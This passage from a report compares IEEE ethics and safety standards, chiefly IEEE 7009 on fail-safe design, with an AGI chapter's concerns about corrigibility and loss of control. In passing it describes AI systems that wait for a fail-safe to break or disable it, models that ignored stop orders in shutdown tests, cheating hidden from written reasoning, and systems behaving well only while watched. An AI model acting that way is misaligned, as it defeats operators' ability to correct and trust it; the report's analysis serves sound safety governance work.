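The developers then have to choose a safe state. On a pavement, standing still with the brakes on is usually good enough. A spring can do this reliably by applying the brakes unless an electric current holds them off, so a power cut also stops the robot. In the middle of a road, standing still is dangerous, but so is driving on blind. The least bad choice might be to creep to the kerb with lights flashing, using the turns of the wheels to track the robot's position, while calling a human operator.

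Reaching a safe state can take more than switching off. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) borrows the term "minimum risk condition" from car safety, where it means a state in which the remaining risk is limited and acceptable. A car reaches that state by pulling over, but a walking robot that loses power may fall on somebody. On Ariane 5, the specification required each guidance unit to shut down its processor after an error. Both did, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

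Some fail-safes need considerable autonomy themselves. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a drone that inspects mines, where it has no satellite navigation and may lose its signal. Its safe response is to retrace its route and land without hitting the walls or starting a fire. This is difficult for a drone that has just had a failure, and engineers must also show that the return flight works.

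The robot may not need to stop if only one sensor fails. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes fail-operational, fail-degraded and fail-safe designs. A fail-operational robot would continue at full performance, and a fail-degraded one might continue slowly. A fail-safe robot would abandon the delivery and go to its safe state.

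The developers also have to test the design, for instance by unplugging sensors in different places. Testing only in simulation is risky. Farrell and colleagues describe another case, a robotic arm for collecting space debris, in which engineers deliberately introduced faults that their monitors could detect. But the tests also showed that some requirements that seemed satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

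Records help investigators when something still goes wrong. *Embodied AI* (2025) recommends "black boxes" that store a robot's sensor data, and if possible its reasoning, from the minutes before an accident.

Finally, an engineer can calculate the residual risk, but the company and its regulators must decide whether it is acceptable. If a company runs 1,000 robots for 2,000 hours each a year, and each robot loses its sensors once every 10,000 hours on average, there will be about 200 such failures a year. If the fail-safe works 99 percent of the time, about two robots a year will lose their sensors and fail to reach a safe state.

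### The same steps for a software agent

Suppose a company gives a general-purpose software agent access to its computers. The company asks the agent to move 100,000 customer records to a new database, delete the records of inactive customers and email the remaining customers about the change.

| Step | Delivery robot | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Define the setting | Pavements and road crossings | Any system the agent can reach |
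| List the failures | Lost or misleading sensor data | Anything from a lost connection to a misunderstood instruction |
| Detect them | Timers and comparison of sensors | Timers for crashes, monitors for unusual behaviour |
| Choose a safe state | At rest, off the road, brakes on | Depends on the task and how far it has got |
| Test | Unplug the sensors | Interrupt the agent during many different tasks |

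A timer can detect a crashed agent just as well as it detects a dead sensor, but the safe state is harder to define. If the agent stops after 40,000 records, the company is left with two incomplete databases, and staff may not know which one to use. Database transactions partly solve this problem. A transaction is a group of changes that a database either completes or cancels as a whole, so the records have a well-defined safe state, which is how they were before the agent started.

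If an agent has already sent 5,000 emails, no mechanism can bring them all back. The agent may also have started other programs that keep running after it stops, which is why the 2015 paper "Corrigibility" required any systems that an AI builds to shut down with it. For a known task like sending emails, developers can plan a safe order of work, putting the irreversible steps last and requiring a person's approval before each one, but for a general-purpose agent they would have to do this for tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

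The idea of a known failure is even harder to apply. Suppose the agent takes "inactive" to mean customers who have not logged in for a month, and deletes thousands who are still paying. Every component has worked, no timer has run out and the database reports success. The failure is the difference between what the company meant and what the agent did, and a fault model for the software does not include the company's intent.

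A monitor can notice that an agent is deleting an unusual number of records only if it has a baseline for comparison. The delivery robot repeats roughly the same journey every day, but a general-purpose agent may never have done its current task before, so false alarms become a serious problem. Suppose the company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day and ten go badly wrong. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the bad tasks and wrongly flags 2 percent of the good ones will raise about 209 alarms, of which only nine are real. If every alarm halts the work, managers will soon want a less sensitive monitor.

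A safe state is easier to choose for the agent while developers are still training it. They can stop its output without leaving a customer's work half done, so producing no output is a reasonable safe state. OpenAI's control system, which cuts off a model's output if the control system itself breaks, uses the same principle as the robot's spring brake. Choosing a safe state becomes harder when people begin to rely on the agent and give it access to important things.

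### How far this is from catastrophic risk

The AGI committee ranked fail-safes as the second line of defence. The first was a system with no reason to get round them. IEEE 7009 is about fail-safes, and its published scope does not mention the first line of defence. The scope of a separate IEEE project, the *Standard for the Implementation of Safeguards, Controls, and Preventive Techniques*, refers to "rogue AI's", but IEEE 7009's has no comparable reference.

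The larger difference is that the two kinds of safety work make different assumptions about the thing that fails. Mud is no more likely to cover a lens when the brakes are out of order, so engineers can treat the two problems as independent and multiply their probabilities. If a dangerous fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and the fail-safe is out of order in one hour out of 10,000, both happen together in one hour out of ten million.

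That calculation fails for a system that aims to do something its operators would prevent and can detect whether the fail-safe is working. Such a system could behave perfectly until the fail-safe broke and then act. Every hour in which the fail-safe was out of order would be dangerous. That is one hour in 10,000, a thousand times as many as calculated. If the system could also disable the fail-safe, the engineers' reliability figure would be of little use.

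A machine can work against its operators without having that aim. According to the reports on the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, a false sensor reading in each case caused automatic software to push the aircraft's nose down, and the software did so again after the pilots corrected it. This looks very much like resistance to correction, but ordinary safety engineering can deal with it, for instance by comparing two sensors. The software could not stop the pilots from cutting power to the motor it controlled, and it could not have learned to. The AGI committee was concerned about systems that might learn to block this kind of intervention.

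The standard arguably reaches further than this. If it covers anomalous behaviour whatever the cause, it would cover an AI that ignored an order to stop, even though nothing in the AI was broken. The 2017 request was also about systems that continue when they should stop, and I would be surprised if that wording excluded a disobedient agent. However, besides detecting the disobedience, a fail-safe mechanism has to respond to it, and the response must work on a system that may be trying to prevent it.

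The best argument for the standard is that some fail-safes work whatever the cause of the trouble. A relief valve on a chemical tank opens when the pressure gets too high, whether because of a worn seal, a confused operator or an AI that has taken over the controls. An AI with access only to the plant's network cannot hold a purely mechanical valve shut. Good fail-safes in power stations, factories and vehicles would therefore limit the damage that a hostile or badly designed AI could do through those systems. They would do less against harm that needs no machinery, such as fraud or manipulation.

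Designing a fail-safe is also useful in itself, because a team that has to name a safe state for its agent before release will discover which of the agent's actions nobody can undo, and can restrict those first. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) includes a related criterion, that robots running on large AI models should move to a safe state when they detect a critical fault or have low confidence, and should put safety ahead of finishing the task. In the shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, some current models ignored an order to stop because they put the task first.

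A company might mistake conformity with IEEE 7009 for proof that a very capable system is safe. *Embodied AI* found that even recently updated robot standards did not address highly autonomous robots capable of advanced reasoning. That finding concerned robot standards in general, but the warning seems to apply to IEEE 7009 too. A developer that follows the standard well will probably have fewer accidents, but will learn little about whether its system would accept correction if it could refuse.

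### P7009.1 and intervention during operation

The working group is now writing a second standard, P7009.1, on what to do when a system already in use behaves anomalously. IEEE approved the project on 12 November 2024, and Wallace chairs it. The group had started gathering literature for it by July of that year, using search terms such as "near miss", "root cause analysis" and "domino". Many of the sources are about hospitals and aviation, where staff have long reported small errors so that others can prevent larger ones.

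According to IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, the new standard, P7009.1, will define capabilities that support interventions as part of a safety management system. Such a system is an organisation's regular arrangement for finding hazards, assigning responsibility and learning from incidents. IEEE 7009 would help the delivery company build a robot that stops when its sensors fail. P7009.1 might help the company notice that twenty robots have stopped at the same crossing this month, decide who can suspend the route and find the cause.

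This approach suits a software agent better than a fixed list of faults does, because people can respond to behaviour that the designers did not foresee. It is also closer to the monitors and tripwires that the AGI committee recommended. But the planned capabilities are meant to "assist" a system in staying safe, which suits a malfunctioning machine better than one that resists the people who intervene. They also depend on someone recognising the anomaly in time, and an agent could delete a database before a safety manager has read the alert.

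P7009.1 is still unpublished. Farrell and colleagues listed it as forthcoming in their June 2026 workshop report. IEEE's usual four-year limit would give the group until about the end of 2028, unless it gets an extension. If the standard takes as long as IEEE 7009 did, it will appear in late 2031.

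## The other 7000-series standards set against the chapter's concerns

Five more documents in the 7000 series cover subjects that the AGI committee also raised. IEEE 7000 is about building people's values into a system, 7001 about transparency, 7003 about bias, 7007 about shared concepts for ethical robots, and 7010 about well-being. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, reviewed four of them while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. *AI Watch* (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023) covers IEEE 7000 and 7010 as published, and 7001 and 7003 as drafts.

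### IEEE 7000 and people's values

IEEE 7000 sets out a process for turning what people value into requirements. According to Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000*, developers explore the context, elicit and rank values, and derive "ethical value requirements" from them. They then design the system based on the risks to those requirements.

To apply these stages to the office-cleaning robot described earlier, its developers would first describe the offices where it will work and everyone it may affect, including staff who never operate it. They would then ask those people what matters to them, using questions drawn from moral philosophy about what good or harm the robot could do, what habits it could encourage and which duties it could breach. Staff might mention privacy, quiet and the safety of their belongings. The developers would rank these values and write requirements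 for them, such as that the robot shall not damage objects on its route. Finally, they would work out how the robot might break each requirement and choose controls, such as a contact sensor or a lower speed near shelves.

The standard requires traceability throughout. An assessor should be able to start from the contact sensor and follow the records back to the requirement, the value and the people who raised it. Soler Garrido and colleagues thought companies could show conformity without much difficulty, because the standard specifies the necessary evidence in detail.

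This process might well have saved the vase if engineers had programmed the robot by hand, since someone would have mentioned breakable objects. It helps less with a robot that learns from rewards, because a written requirement does not determine what the robot learns. Its developers could have an excellent register of office workers' values and still end up with a robot that hides messes from its camera. The AGI committee worried both about overlooked requirements and about systems that learn something other than what was required, and IEEE 7000 mainly addresses the first problem.

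Soler Garrido and colleagues found other limits. The standard does not assess whether a company has chosen good values, although the company must give priority to legal requirements. The process covers early design much better than deployment and monitoring, and it works better for products with a well-defined setting than for general-purpose AI. An AGI developer would have trouble with the first stage, because the system could affect almost anyone and users could give it any task they thought of.

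The AGI committee had no visible part in writing the standard. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international edition, lists 43 members of the working group and 77 people in the balloting group, and none of the committee's six members from 2016 is among them. The working group replied to more than a thousand comments over three ballots.

### IEEE 7001 and the levels of transparency

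The First Edition's principle that the basis of a decision should always be discoverable was too vague to test. IEEE 7001 replaces it with scales. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the draft standard, which distinguishes five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each audience has its own levels from 0 to 5, and an assessor only has to decide whether a system has the feature that a level requires. The table gives simplified versions of two of the scales, as they apply to robots.

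| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the scene before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and actions |
| 3 | An explanation of what the robot has just done, on request | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
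| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if...?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The published standard kept the five levels for each audience, from minimally acceptable to stringent, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

In the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, so a good manual could be enough. Winfield and colleagues therefore thought a bare claim of compliance would be misleading, and that companies should state the level for every audience. In their example, a company designing a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals chooses level 3 for accident investigators, and explains that it doesn't go higher because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. A company whose system does learn could not give that justification.

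The working group considered near-term advances in AI, and to some extent medium-term ones, but deliberately left out AGI and machine consciousness. It thought IEEE could update the standard if those topics became relevant.

The standard also has a different purpose from the AGI committee's advice on transparency. It serves a user who wants to know why a care robot woke her at three in the morning, or an investigator who wants to know why it dropped a tray. The AGI committee wanted to know whether a system would still behave well after it became more capable or moved into a much larger world. Level 4 for users comes closest, because it is about prediction. Winfield and colleagues give the example of someone asking a robot what it would do if she fell. But the answer describes how the robot, as it is now, would act in a situation the user has thought of.

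IEEE 7001 also requires the information to be honest, meaning neither false nor deceptive, which is hard to check for a trained network. According to a draft ISO/IEC specification on explaining AI, cited by Soler Garrido and colleagues, researchers still did not know whether the explanations produced by several methods reflected how the system had reached its decision. In the Google training run described earlier, an investigator who relied on the model's written reasoning would have missed a good deal of cheating.

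Winfield and colleagues acknowledged such problems. They reported evidence that explanations can make people too confident in a model. Members of the group also discussed whether a system is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but cannot understand its emergent behaviour, as may be the case with a neural network. The AGI committee faced a very similar problem, which the standard does not solve. Winfield and colleagues argue that an assessment is still useful if it reveals what nobody can explain.

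### IEEE 7003 and the choice of a measure

IEEE 7003 helps developers find and reduce unjustified bias in algorithms. The draft that Soler Garrido and colleagues read required developers to identify the people a system might affect, check whether its data represented them, and document the risks. Developers also had to define measures of bias and justify them in light of the system's purpose.

The justification matters because reasonable measures can conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 60 in the first group and 40 in the second would repay. A perfectly accurate system approves exactly those people. It treats the groups equally if the measure is errors, since it makes none, but it favours the first group by 60 percent to 40 if the measure is approval rates. The bank could approve 50 from each group, but would then have to refuse ten people who would repay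 and lend to ten who would not. In this case no system can both avoid errors and approve the two groups at the same rate, so the bank has to decide which matters more and explain why.

This is a small version of the misspecified objective, since the bank is using a number to stand for something people care about and the number can leave something out. The draft also partly covered two of the AGI committee's other concerns by requiring developers to watch for declining performance when the data changed and to consider whether human supervisors might become complacent.

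But the standard is about unfair treatment, and an AI system could take over a company's computers without discriminating against anyone. The January 2022 draft also lacked detail on how to tell justified from unjustified bias and how to decide whether to go ahead with a system, though the text published in 2024 may well have filled those gaps.

### IEEE 7007 and IEEE 7010

IEEE 7007 is a set of ontologies, which are formal dictionaries that define concepts and the relations between them so that people and software can use them consistently. They cover ethical norms, privacy, transparency and accountability, and the handling of ethical violations. A simple ontology might define a norm as a rule that applies to an agent in certain situations, and a violation as an action by the agent that breaks the rule. If a care robot entered a bedroom against its owner's instructions, two companies using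 these definitions would both record a violation.

That is useful for comparing incidents, and it resembles the layers of common-sense knowledge that the AGI committee recommended in 2017. But a precise definition of a violation does not by itself make a machine avoid one.

IEEE 7010 describes how to assess a system's effect on human well-being. It is a recommended practice, so it advises steps that a stricter standard would require. Developers choose indicators, collect data from users and other people, improve the system and repeat the assessment throughout the system's life. The indicators include economic fairness, ecological health and access to employment, as well as people's own reports of how they are doing.

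One common measure of this last kind asks people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Suppose a video app's users report an average of 7.0 before a redesign and 6.9 afterwards. If individual answers typically differ from the average by about 2 points, and the company surveys 1,000 people each time, the standard error of the difference is

√(2² / 1,000 + 2² / 1,000) ≈ 0.09

The drop could easily be chance. With 10,000 people in each survey, the standard error falls to about 0.03, and the company should take the drop seriously, though something other than the redesign might have caused it.

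Such a survey could reveal a badly chosen objective. An app that maximises viewing time may do well by its own measure while making its users unhappy. Soler Garrido and colleagues thought that the method suited broad trends better than the risks of individual products. The method also works only if harm builds slowly enough for a company to notice and correct it, and a loss of control may happen too quickly for that.

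### How closely the standards match the chapter

The table compares these five documents, and IEEE 7009 on fail-safe design, with the main concerns of the AGI chapter. "Required" means a developer must address the subject to conform. "Touched on" means the document covers a narrower or related point, or only recommends action. "Absent" means neither the published descriptions nor the reviews mention the subject. The marks for 7007 and 7009 are the least certain because they rest on brief descriptions of what the standards cover.

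| Concern | 7000 | 7001 | 7003 | 7007 | 7009 | 7010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified goals | Touched on | Touched on | Touched on | Absent | Absent | Touched on |
| Transparency | Required | Required | Touched on | Touched on | Absent | Touched on |
| Contained testing | Absent | Touched on | Touched on | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Graceful failure | Absent | Absent | Touched on | Absent | Required | Absent |
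| Corrigibility | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Touched on | Absent |
| Safe by design | Touched on | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Review boards | Touched on | Touched on | Touched on | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Openness | Absent | Touched on | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Shared benefit | Touched on | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Touched on |

Only three of the 54 cells are marked "required", and even in those the standards' aims differ from the chapter's. IEEE 7000 requires developers to tell people about a system's ethical risks and how they dealt with them, whereas the chapter is concerned with understanding how the system reasons.

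Many of the weaker matches also rest mostly on shared wording. At level 3 for safety certifiers, IEEE 7001 requires a simulation of the robot to convince a certifier that the robot works, whereas the AGI committee wanted contained environments so that a dangerous system could not harm anyone during tests. At level 3 for lawyers, a company needs processes for ethical governance, which might include a review board but don't have to. IEEE 7000 is like "safe by design" in that developers consider harm before they build anything, but the controls they choose may still be external restrictions, which the committee thought should only be a backup.

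The corrigibility row is one of the emptiest in the table. Soler Garrido and colleagues found that IEEE 7001 helped people understand a system but did little to help them control it or intervene. They found the same gap in the related ISO/IEC specification, and suggested that a separate ISO/IEC document on controllability, then at an early stage, might fill it. The gap is a little surprising, because the First Edition recommends that people always keep control of A/IS. That recommendation didn't depend on a theory of superintelligence, yet only IEEE 7009 among these six documents seems to cover even part of it.

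### Who uses the standards

IEEE 7000 has the best record of adoption. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, adopted it in November 2022 under a fast-track procedure. Austrian Standards began certifying individuals in the method in July 2024, and that October the City of Vienna announced that it would use the standard to improve an online portal for residents. A European Defence Agency white paper recommends it for designing military AI. NATO includes it in a list of standards, though this does not show that anyone follows it.

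These examples come from city government and defence, not from the companies that build the most capable models. There also seems to be no count of how many organisations conform to any standard in the series. By comparison, *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) reports that ISO's environmental management standard had over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017.

Regulators could change this by referring to the standards in law. Cihon looked for government mandates to use IEEE standards and found none, but missed at least one kind. Many American states require power companies to follow the National Electrical Safety Code, which IEEE publishes. No similar mandate for the 7000 series is apparent. Its absence would not be unusual, since Fisher and colleagues noted that regulators leave many existing standards unused.

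The EU's AI Act is the most obvious opportunity for IEEE standards to gain legal weight. The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows an accepted harmonised standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirements. Following an IEEE standard does not create that presumption unless the European bodies adopt the standard.

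Soler Garrido and colleagues scored each document by how well it covered the requirements in the draft Act. Two experts reviewed each document separately and then agreed on scores from 0 to 1. Each score is roughly the breadth of coverage multiplied by its depth, so a document that covered three-quarters of a requirement in three-quarters of the ideal depth would score 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56.

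| Document | Best-covered requirement | Score | Score for human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000 | Risk management | 0.56 | None given |
| P7001 draft | Record keeping | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| P7003 draft | Data and data governance | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| IEEE 7010 | Risk management | 0.38 | None given |

These scores are good, given that IEEE did not write the documents for the Act and two were still drafts. The reviewers recommended 7000, 7001 and 7003 as sources for the European standards. They were less keen on the highest levels of transparency in 7001, because the Commission wanted proven methods and explainable AI was still largely experimental. Preferring proven methods makes sense in a legal standard, but it would exclude most of what the AGI committee recommended.

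IEEE's influence on the final European standards is still unclear. The European bodies have long-standing agreements with ISO and IEC that make it easier to adopt their work. This gives IEEE 7000 an advantage over the rest of the series. The Joint Research Centre's *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* found that the international standards under consideration covered the EU AI Act only partly, and that new European standards were due to fill many of the gaps. CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* is a guide to the resulting standards, which a joint committee of the two bodies is writing.

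### Can consensus standards deal with catastrophic risk?

Cihon made the fullest case that standards can help with the chapter's concerns, in a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published a month after the First Edition. Carrick Flynn of the AGI committee had worked at the same institute, so this was partly the same community pursuing its concerns through standards. Cihon argued that international standards could spread safe practices, help rival laboratories trust each other and build a culture of responsibility. Standards bodies already had experts, ways of settling technical disagreements and worldwide reach. Cihon singled out two IEEE projects, P7009 and P7001, as relevant to advanced AI, and suggested that P7001's measures of transparency might help countries monitor a future agreement.

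Cihon also explained why safety standards are harder to spread than standards like Wi-Fi. Makers of Wi-Fi equipment want to use the common standard because their products are worth more if they work with everyone else's. Safety can be more like a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to spend six months on safety tests. Each gains 3 points if both do the tests and 1 point if both skip them. If only one does them, it gains 0 and its rival gains 4. Whatever the other company does, a company gains one more point by skipping the tests. An audit that deducts 2 points for skipping reverses this, so both companies do the tests.

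A safety standard usually needs someone to enforce it. Customers can refuse to buy a delivery robot without a certificate, and governments can use regulation or their own purchasing. But a model in training has no customers yet. Cihon concluded that market forces were too weak to spread standards for basic research, and that standards governing how researchers do fundamental work had no precedent. World trade rules, which push countries towards international standards, apply only to products and closely related processes. The AGI committee wanted precautions to begin during research, when these incentives are weakest.

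Another problem in 2019 was that the leading AI laboratories that cared about long-term risks took little part in writing standards. Cihon thought they should join, since experts who did the work could have a large influence. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) still described international work as mostly about market efficiency and ethical concerns, but it cited Cihon for this, so it is not independent evidence that the focus had stayed the same. It added that people who call for standards on advanced AI often don't make clear what kind they mean.

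Some critics think it is too early for such standards. A commenter on *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety*, a forum post about "transformative" AI, argued that researchers first need better ways to measure and assess AI systems. IEEE 7001 partly answers this objection. Many people had thought transparency too vague to test, but the standard made it testable by using features that an assessor can see, such as a log or a manual. Nobody has identified an equally visible sign that a system would accept correction if it could refuse.

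A more serious objection is that standards take a long time to write. In October 2024 the Joint Research Centre reported that work on standards for the AI Act was taking longer than expected because committee members found it hard to agree on what to cover. Those standards mostly concern familiar problems such as data quality and record keeping. Agreement about loss of control would presumably take longer, though engineers and AI safety researchers might at least learn from the discussion where they disagree.

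Who takes part in writing standards also matters. The European Ombudsman has described a 2025 complaint about the transparency of the European process and the mix of experts on the committee. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* makes the broader point that voluntary, industry-led standards become harder to separate from politics when they touch on complex social questions. One such question is how much catastrophic risk to accept, on which an expert in sensors has no special authority.

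Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, objected that the IEEE 7000 series, the AI Act and similar frameworks often lack enforceable controls. Catapang proposed "gates" at each stage of development, where a model would move forward if it met measurable thresholds and otherwise return to an earlier version. The gates resemble the special reviews that the AGI committee recommended, and would be much easier to put into a standard than advice to be careful. Catapang has published a plan for testing the gates but does not claim that they work better than existing methods.

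The EU has meanwhile taken a faster route for the most capable models. In July 2025 it published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. The code lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Until a harmonised standard is available, companies can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

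The code's drafters did not need 75 percent of a balloting group to agree that loss of control was a real danger, and the law behind the code gives companies a reason to take it seriously. A consensus standard could still be useful later, for example to specify how to test whether a model obeys an order to stop. Engineers could then settle the details of the test without first having to agree on whether the risk deserved one.

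## IEEE's work on advanced AI after 2019

Since 2019 IEEE has renewed the Global Initiative and opened many standards projects on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and on AI agents. One of them, P3395, includes "rogue AI's" in its official scope, but members of its working group have since written that they will not deal with AGI.

### The Global Initiative 2.0

The Initiative's executive committee agreed on the renewal in 2023. According to IEEE SA's *The IEEE Global Initiative 2.0 on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, the new version will write a report called "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance" and work in four areas:

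- exploring a new family of standards for generative AI and large language models
- toolkits for particular industries and parts of government
- a community of "AI Safety Champions" who share expertise and good practice
- a campaign to make the 7000 series better known

IEEE does not name a leader there. In an interview for the Carnegie Council's *Beneficial AI*, the host introduced Raja Chatila as the Initiative's chair. Chatila also chaired the original Initiative, so the leadership may not have changed.

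IEEE lists no finished work by the renewed Initiative and, as of late 2026, does not seem to have published the governance report. Most of IEEE's projects on generative AI have come from a different body, the Computer Society's AI standards committee.

IEEE's description of the renewal does not mention AGI, superintelligence or the old AGI chapter. The danger it discusses most is disinformation, which IEEE thinks could damage politics and public trust. Disinformation could harm a whole society without anyone losing control of an AI system.

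### "Safety first" instead of managing risk

IEEE wants AI governance to do more than mitigate risks. Under its "Safety First Principle", developers would build safety into a system from the start and assess it throughout the system's life. IEEE has published very little of its argument for this. On both of its web pages about the renewal, the sentence describing what the change would challenge is incomplete, ending at "the risk-centric".

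The argument might be as follows. Suppose a company expects a model to bring benefits worth $50 million a year, and thinks the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected loss is $10 million a year, so the company releases the model. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $100 million a year and the release was a mistake. Nobody can reliably tell these two probabilities apart for a kind of disaster that has never happened. A rule that developers must first show a system to be safe would stop them from relying on such a guess.

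But the rule needs a definition of "safe". If it means freedom from unacceptable risk, as in machine safety, someone still has to estimate the risk. IEEE SA acknowledges part of this problem on the Initiative's group page, where it says that safety is a well-established idea in reliability engineering, but people often misunderstand it when they apply it to systems that combine technology and society. IEEE SA does not explain on that page how they should understand it.

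Other parts of IEEE still recommend managing risk. In a letter to the US Agency for International Development (USAID), IEEE-USA (2024), which deals with US public policy, advised combining a "risk-based approach" with one based on impacts.

The Initiative's "Safety by Design" is about when developers deal with safety, whereas the AGI committee used "safe by design" to describe a finished system that does not depend on external restrictions. Suppose a company plans from the first day to block misleading messages from its sales assistant with a filter, and the assistant learns during training to mislead customers. The company can reasonably claim to have practised safety by design, but the committee would have rejected the assistant because its safety depends on the filter.

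On timing the two agree, since the committee also wanted teams to think about safety early.

IEEE uses "safety by design" more narrowly in P3462, a recommended practice on protecting children from sexual abuse involving generative models. Its safeguards cover development, deployment and maintenance. A developer might remove abusive images from the training data, which comes close to the committee's idea because the model never learns from them. A filter on the model's output could also count as a safeguard under P3462, even though it is an external restriction.

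### P3396 and the focus on outcomes

P3396 is a recommended practice for defining and evaluating AI risk, safety, trustworthiness and responsibility. IEEE SA approved the project on 21 September 2023, and the working group was still drafting the text in October 2026. The official scope covers the whole life of an AI application and is broad enough to include loss of control and catastrophic harm, though it mentions neither.

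Tong, Cortês and colleagues (2025) explain the thinking behind the project in *A First-Principles Based Risk Assessment Framework and the IEEE P3396 Standard*. They distinguish process risk, which comes from how people build or operate a system, from outcome risk, which comes from what the system does in the world. They give priority to outcome risk because a model's transparency and documentation don't determine whether it causes harm.

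They then sort AI output into four types, each with its own dangers.

| Type of output | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A fake video of a real person | Deception |
| Knowledge | An answer to a factual question | Misinformation |
| Decision or plan | Advice to take a medicine | Injury, financial loss or unfair treatment |
| Control token | A password or a command to a computer | A security breach or an unauthorised action |

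Each type comes with duties for developers, companies that deploy AI and users, and in some cases for regulators. If an AI system can issue commands, for instance, the deploying company should strictly limit its autonomy, run its code in isolation and review its actions. These measures would help with the software agent described earlier, which deleted the records of paying customers, because the deletion was a command that someone should have reviewed first.

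These precautions resemble the AGI committee's boxes and limits on actions. But Tong and colleagues also argue that an imperfectly built system may pose little danger "if its outputs are benign". The committee had reason to doubt this, because a system might behave well while it is weak or while people are watching, and badly later. Its harmless output would then be little evidence that it is safe, and the best evidence of danger might be how its developers trained it, which Tong and colleagues would classify as process risk.

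They also treat AI as a tool, not an agent with responsibilities of its own, to avoid a "responsibility gap" in which a machine acts and no person answers for the result. That is a good reason to hold a company responsible for its AI, but it doesn't settle whether the AI might resist its operators. A company that accepts full responsibility may still need a shutdown mechanism that works even if the AI ignores orders.

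Tong and colleagues cite an essay by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, two of the AGI committee's main sources, but only to support an ethics that tries to minimise suffering. They leave autonomous AI agents to future work, when they will check whether the four types are enough. According to a disclaimer, their paper gives their own views and is not an IEEE standard, so the finished practice may differ.

### P3395 and "rogue AI's"

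IEEE approved P3395, a standard on safeguards and controls for AI models, on the same day as P3396. The scope of P3395 lists four risks: "malicious use, AI race, organizational risks, and rogue AI's". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which the Center for AI Safety had published three months earlier, has the same four categories in the same order. IEEE does not credit the paper, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The paper's rogue AI category is about losing control of AI systems, which was also the AGI committee's concern.

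In the working group's first white paper, *AI Horizon Scanning*, Cortês, Liddle and colleagues (2024) took a very different view, writing that they saw "no threat to human existence" from AGI and that the group's work would not cover risks from AGI in any form. Marina Cortês, a physicist at the University of Lisbon, chairs the group.

They reasoned that worrying about a distant apocalypse might distract people from the dangers of existing AI, and that predictions of doom might convince people that nothing they do will help. They also compared AI with radio, which commentators in the 1920s expected to bring world peace and commentators in the 1930s expected to end democracy.

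The concern about distraction is reasonable for volunteers with limited time. The comparison with radio is weaker, because it is only one example and a radio cannot act on its own. Cortês and colleagues also noted that the organisers of a prize for AGI research claimed progress had stalled, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio disagreed. The claim of a stall is outdated, given the general-purpose models of 2026.

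The main risk the white paper identifies in existing systems is cascade failure, in which a fault in one system spreads to others that depend on it. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software disabled about 8.5 million computers around the world. The update did not involve AI, but Cortês and colleagues fear similar failures if essential services come to depend on the same AI models. For example, if 200 hospitals used one model to read blood tests, a bad update could make them all misread the same results at once.

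The group recommends testing updates before release, controlling which software has high system privileges, and forbidding single points of failure in critical infrastructure. It warns that "Loss of any essential subsystem can cause the whole edifice to collapse", where "edifice" means civilisation. So the group takes catastrophic harm seriously, but expects it to come from narrow AI in fragile networks. Its precautions would also limit what an uncontrolled AI could do to those networks.

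In January 2024 OpenAI reported that a model had given people no statistically significant help in creating biological threats. Cortês and colleagues objected that the sample was too small to rule out an effect, and that a company afraid of a bad result has an incentive to run studies that would miss it. The second objection supports the AGI committee's doubt that teams could judge their own projects, which was part of its reason for recommending review boards.

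The white paper is not an IEEE position and cannot change P3395's official scope, which still included rogue AI in October 2026. The group could satisfy that wording by covering narrow systems that exceed their limits, without discussing AGI. The group was still drafting the standard, and IEEE's usual four-year limit gives both P3395 and P3396 until about the end of 2027.

### Projects on generative models and agents

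A subcommittee of the AI standards committee coordinates IEEE's work on large models. IEEE SA's *Generative AI and Foundation Model Subcommittee* lists twenty members, including people from Alibaba, Shanghai AI Lab, SenseTime, Intel and Apple. It lists nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, and their absence may make it harder for the subcommittee to write standards that those companies will use.

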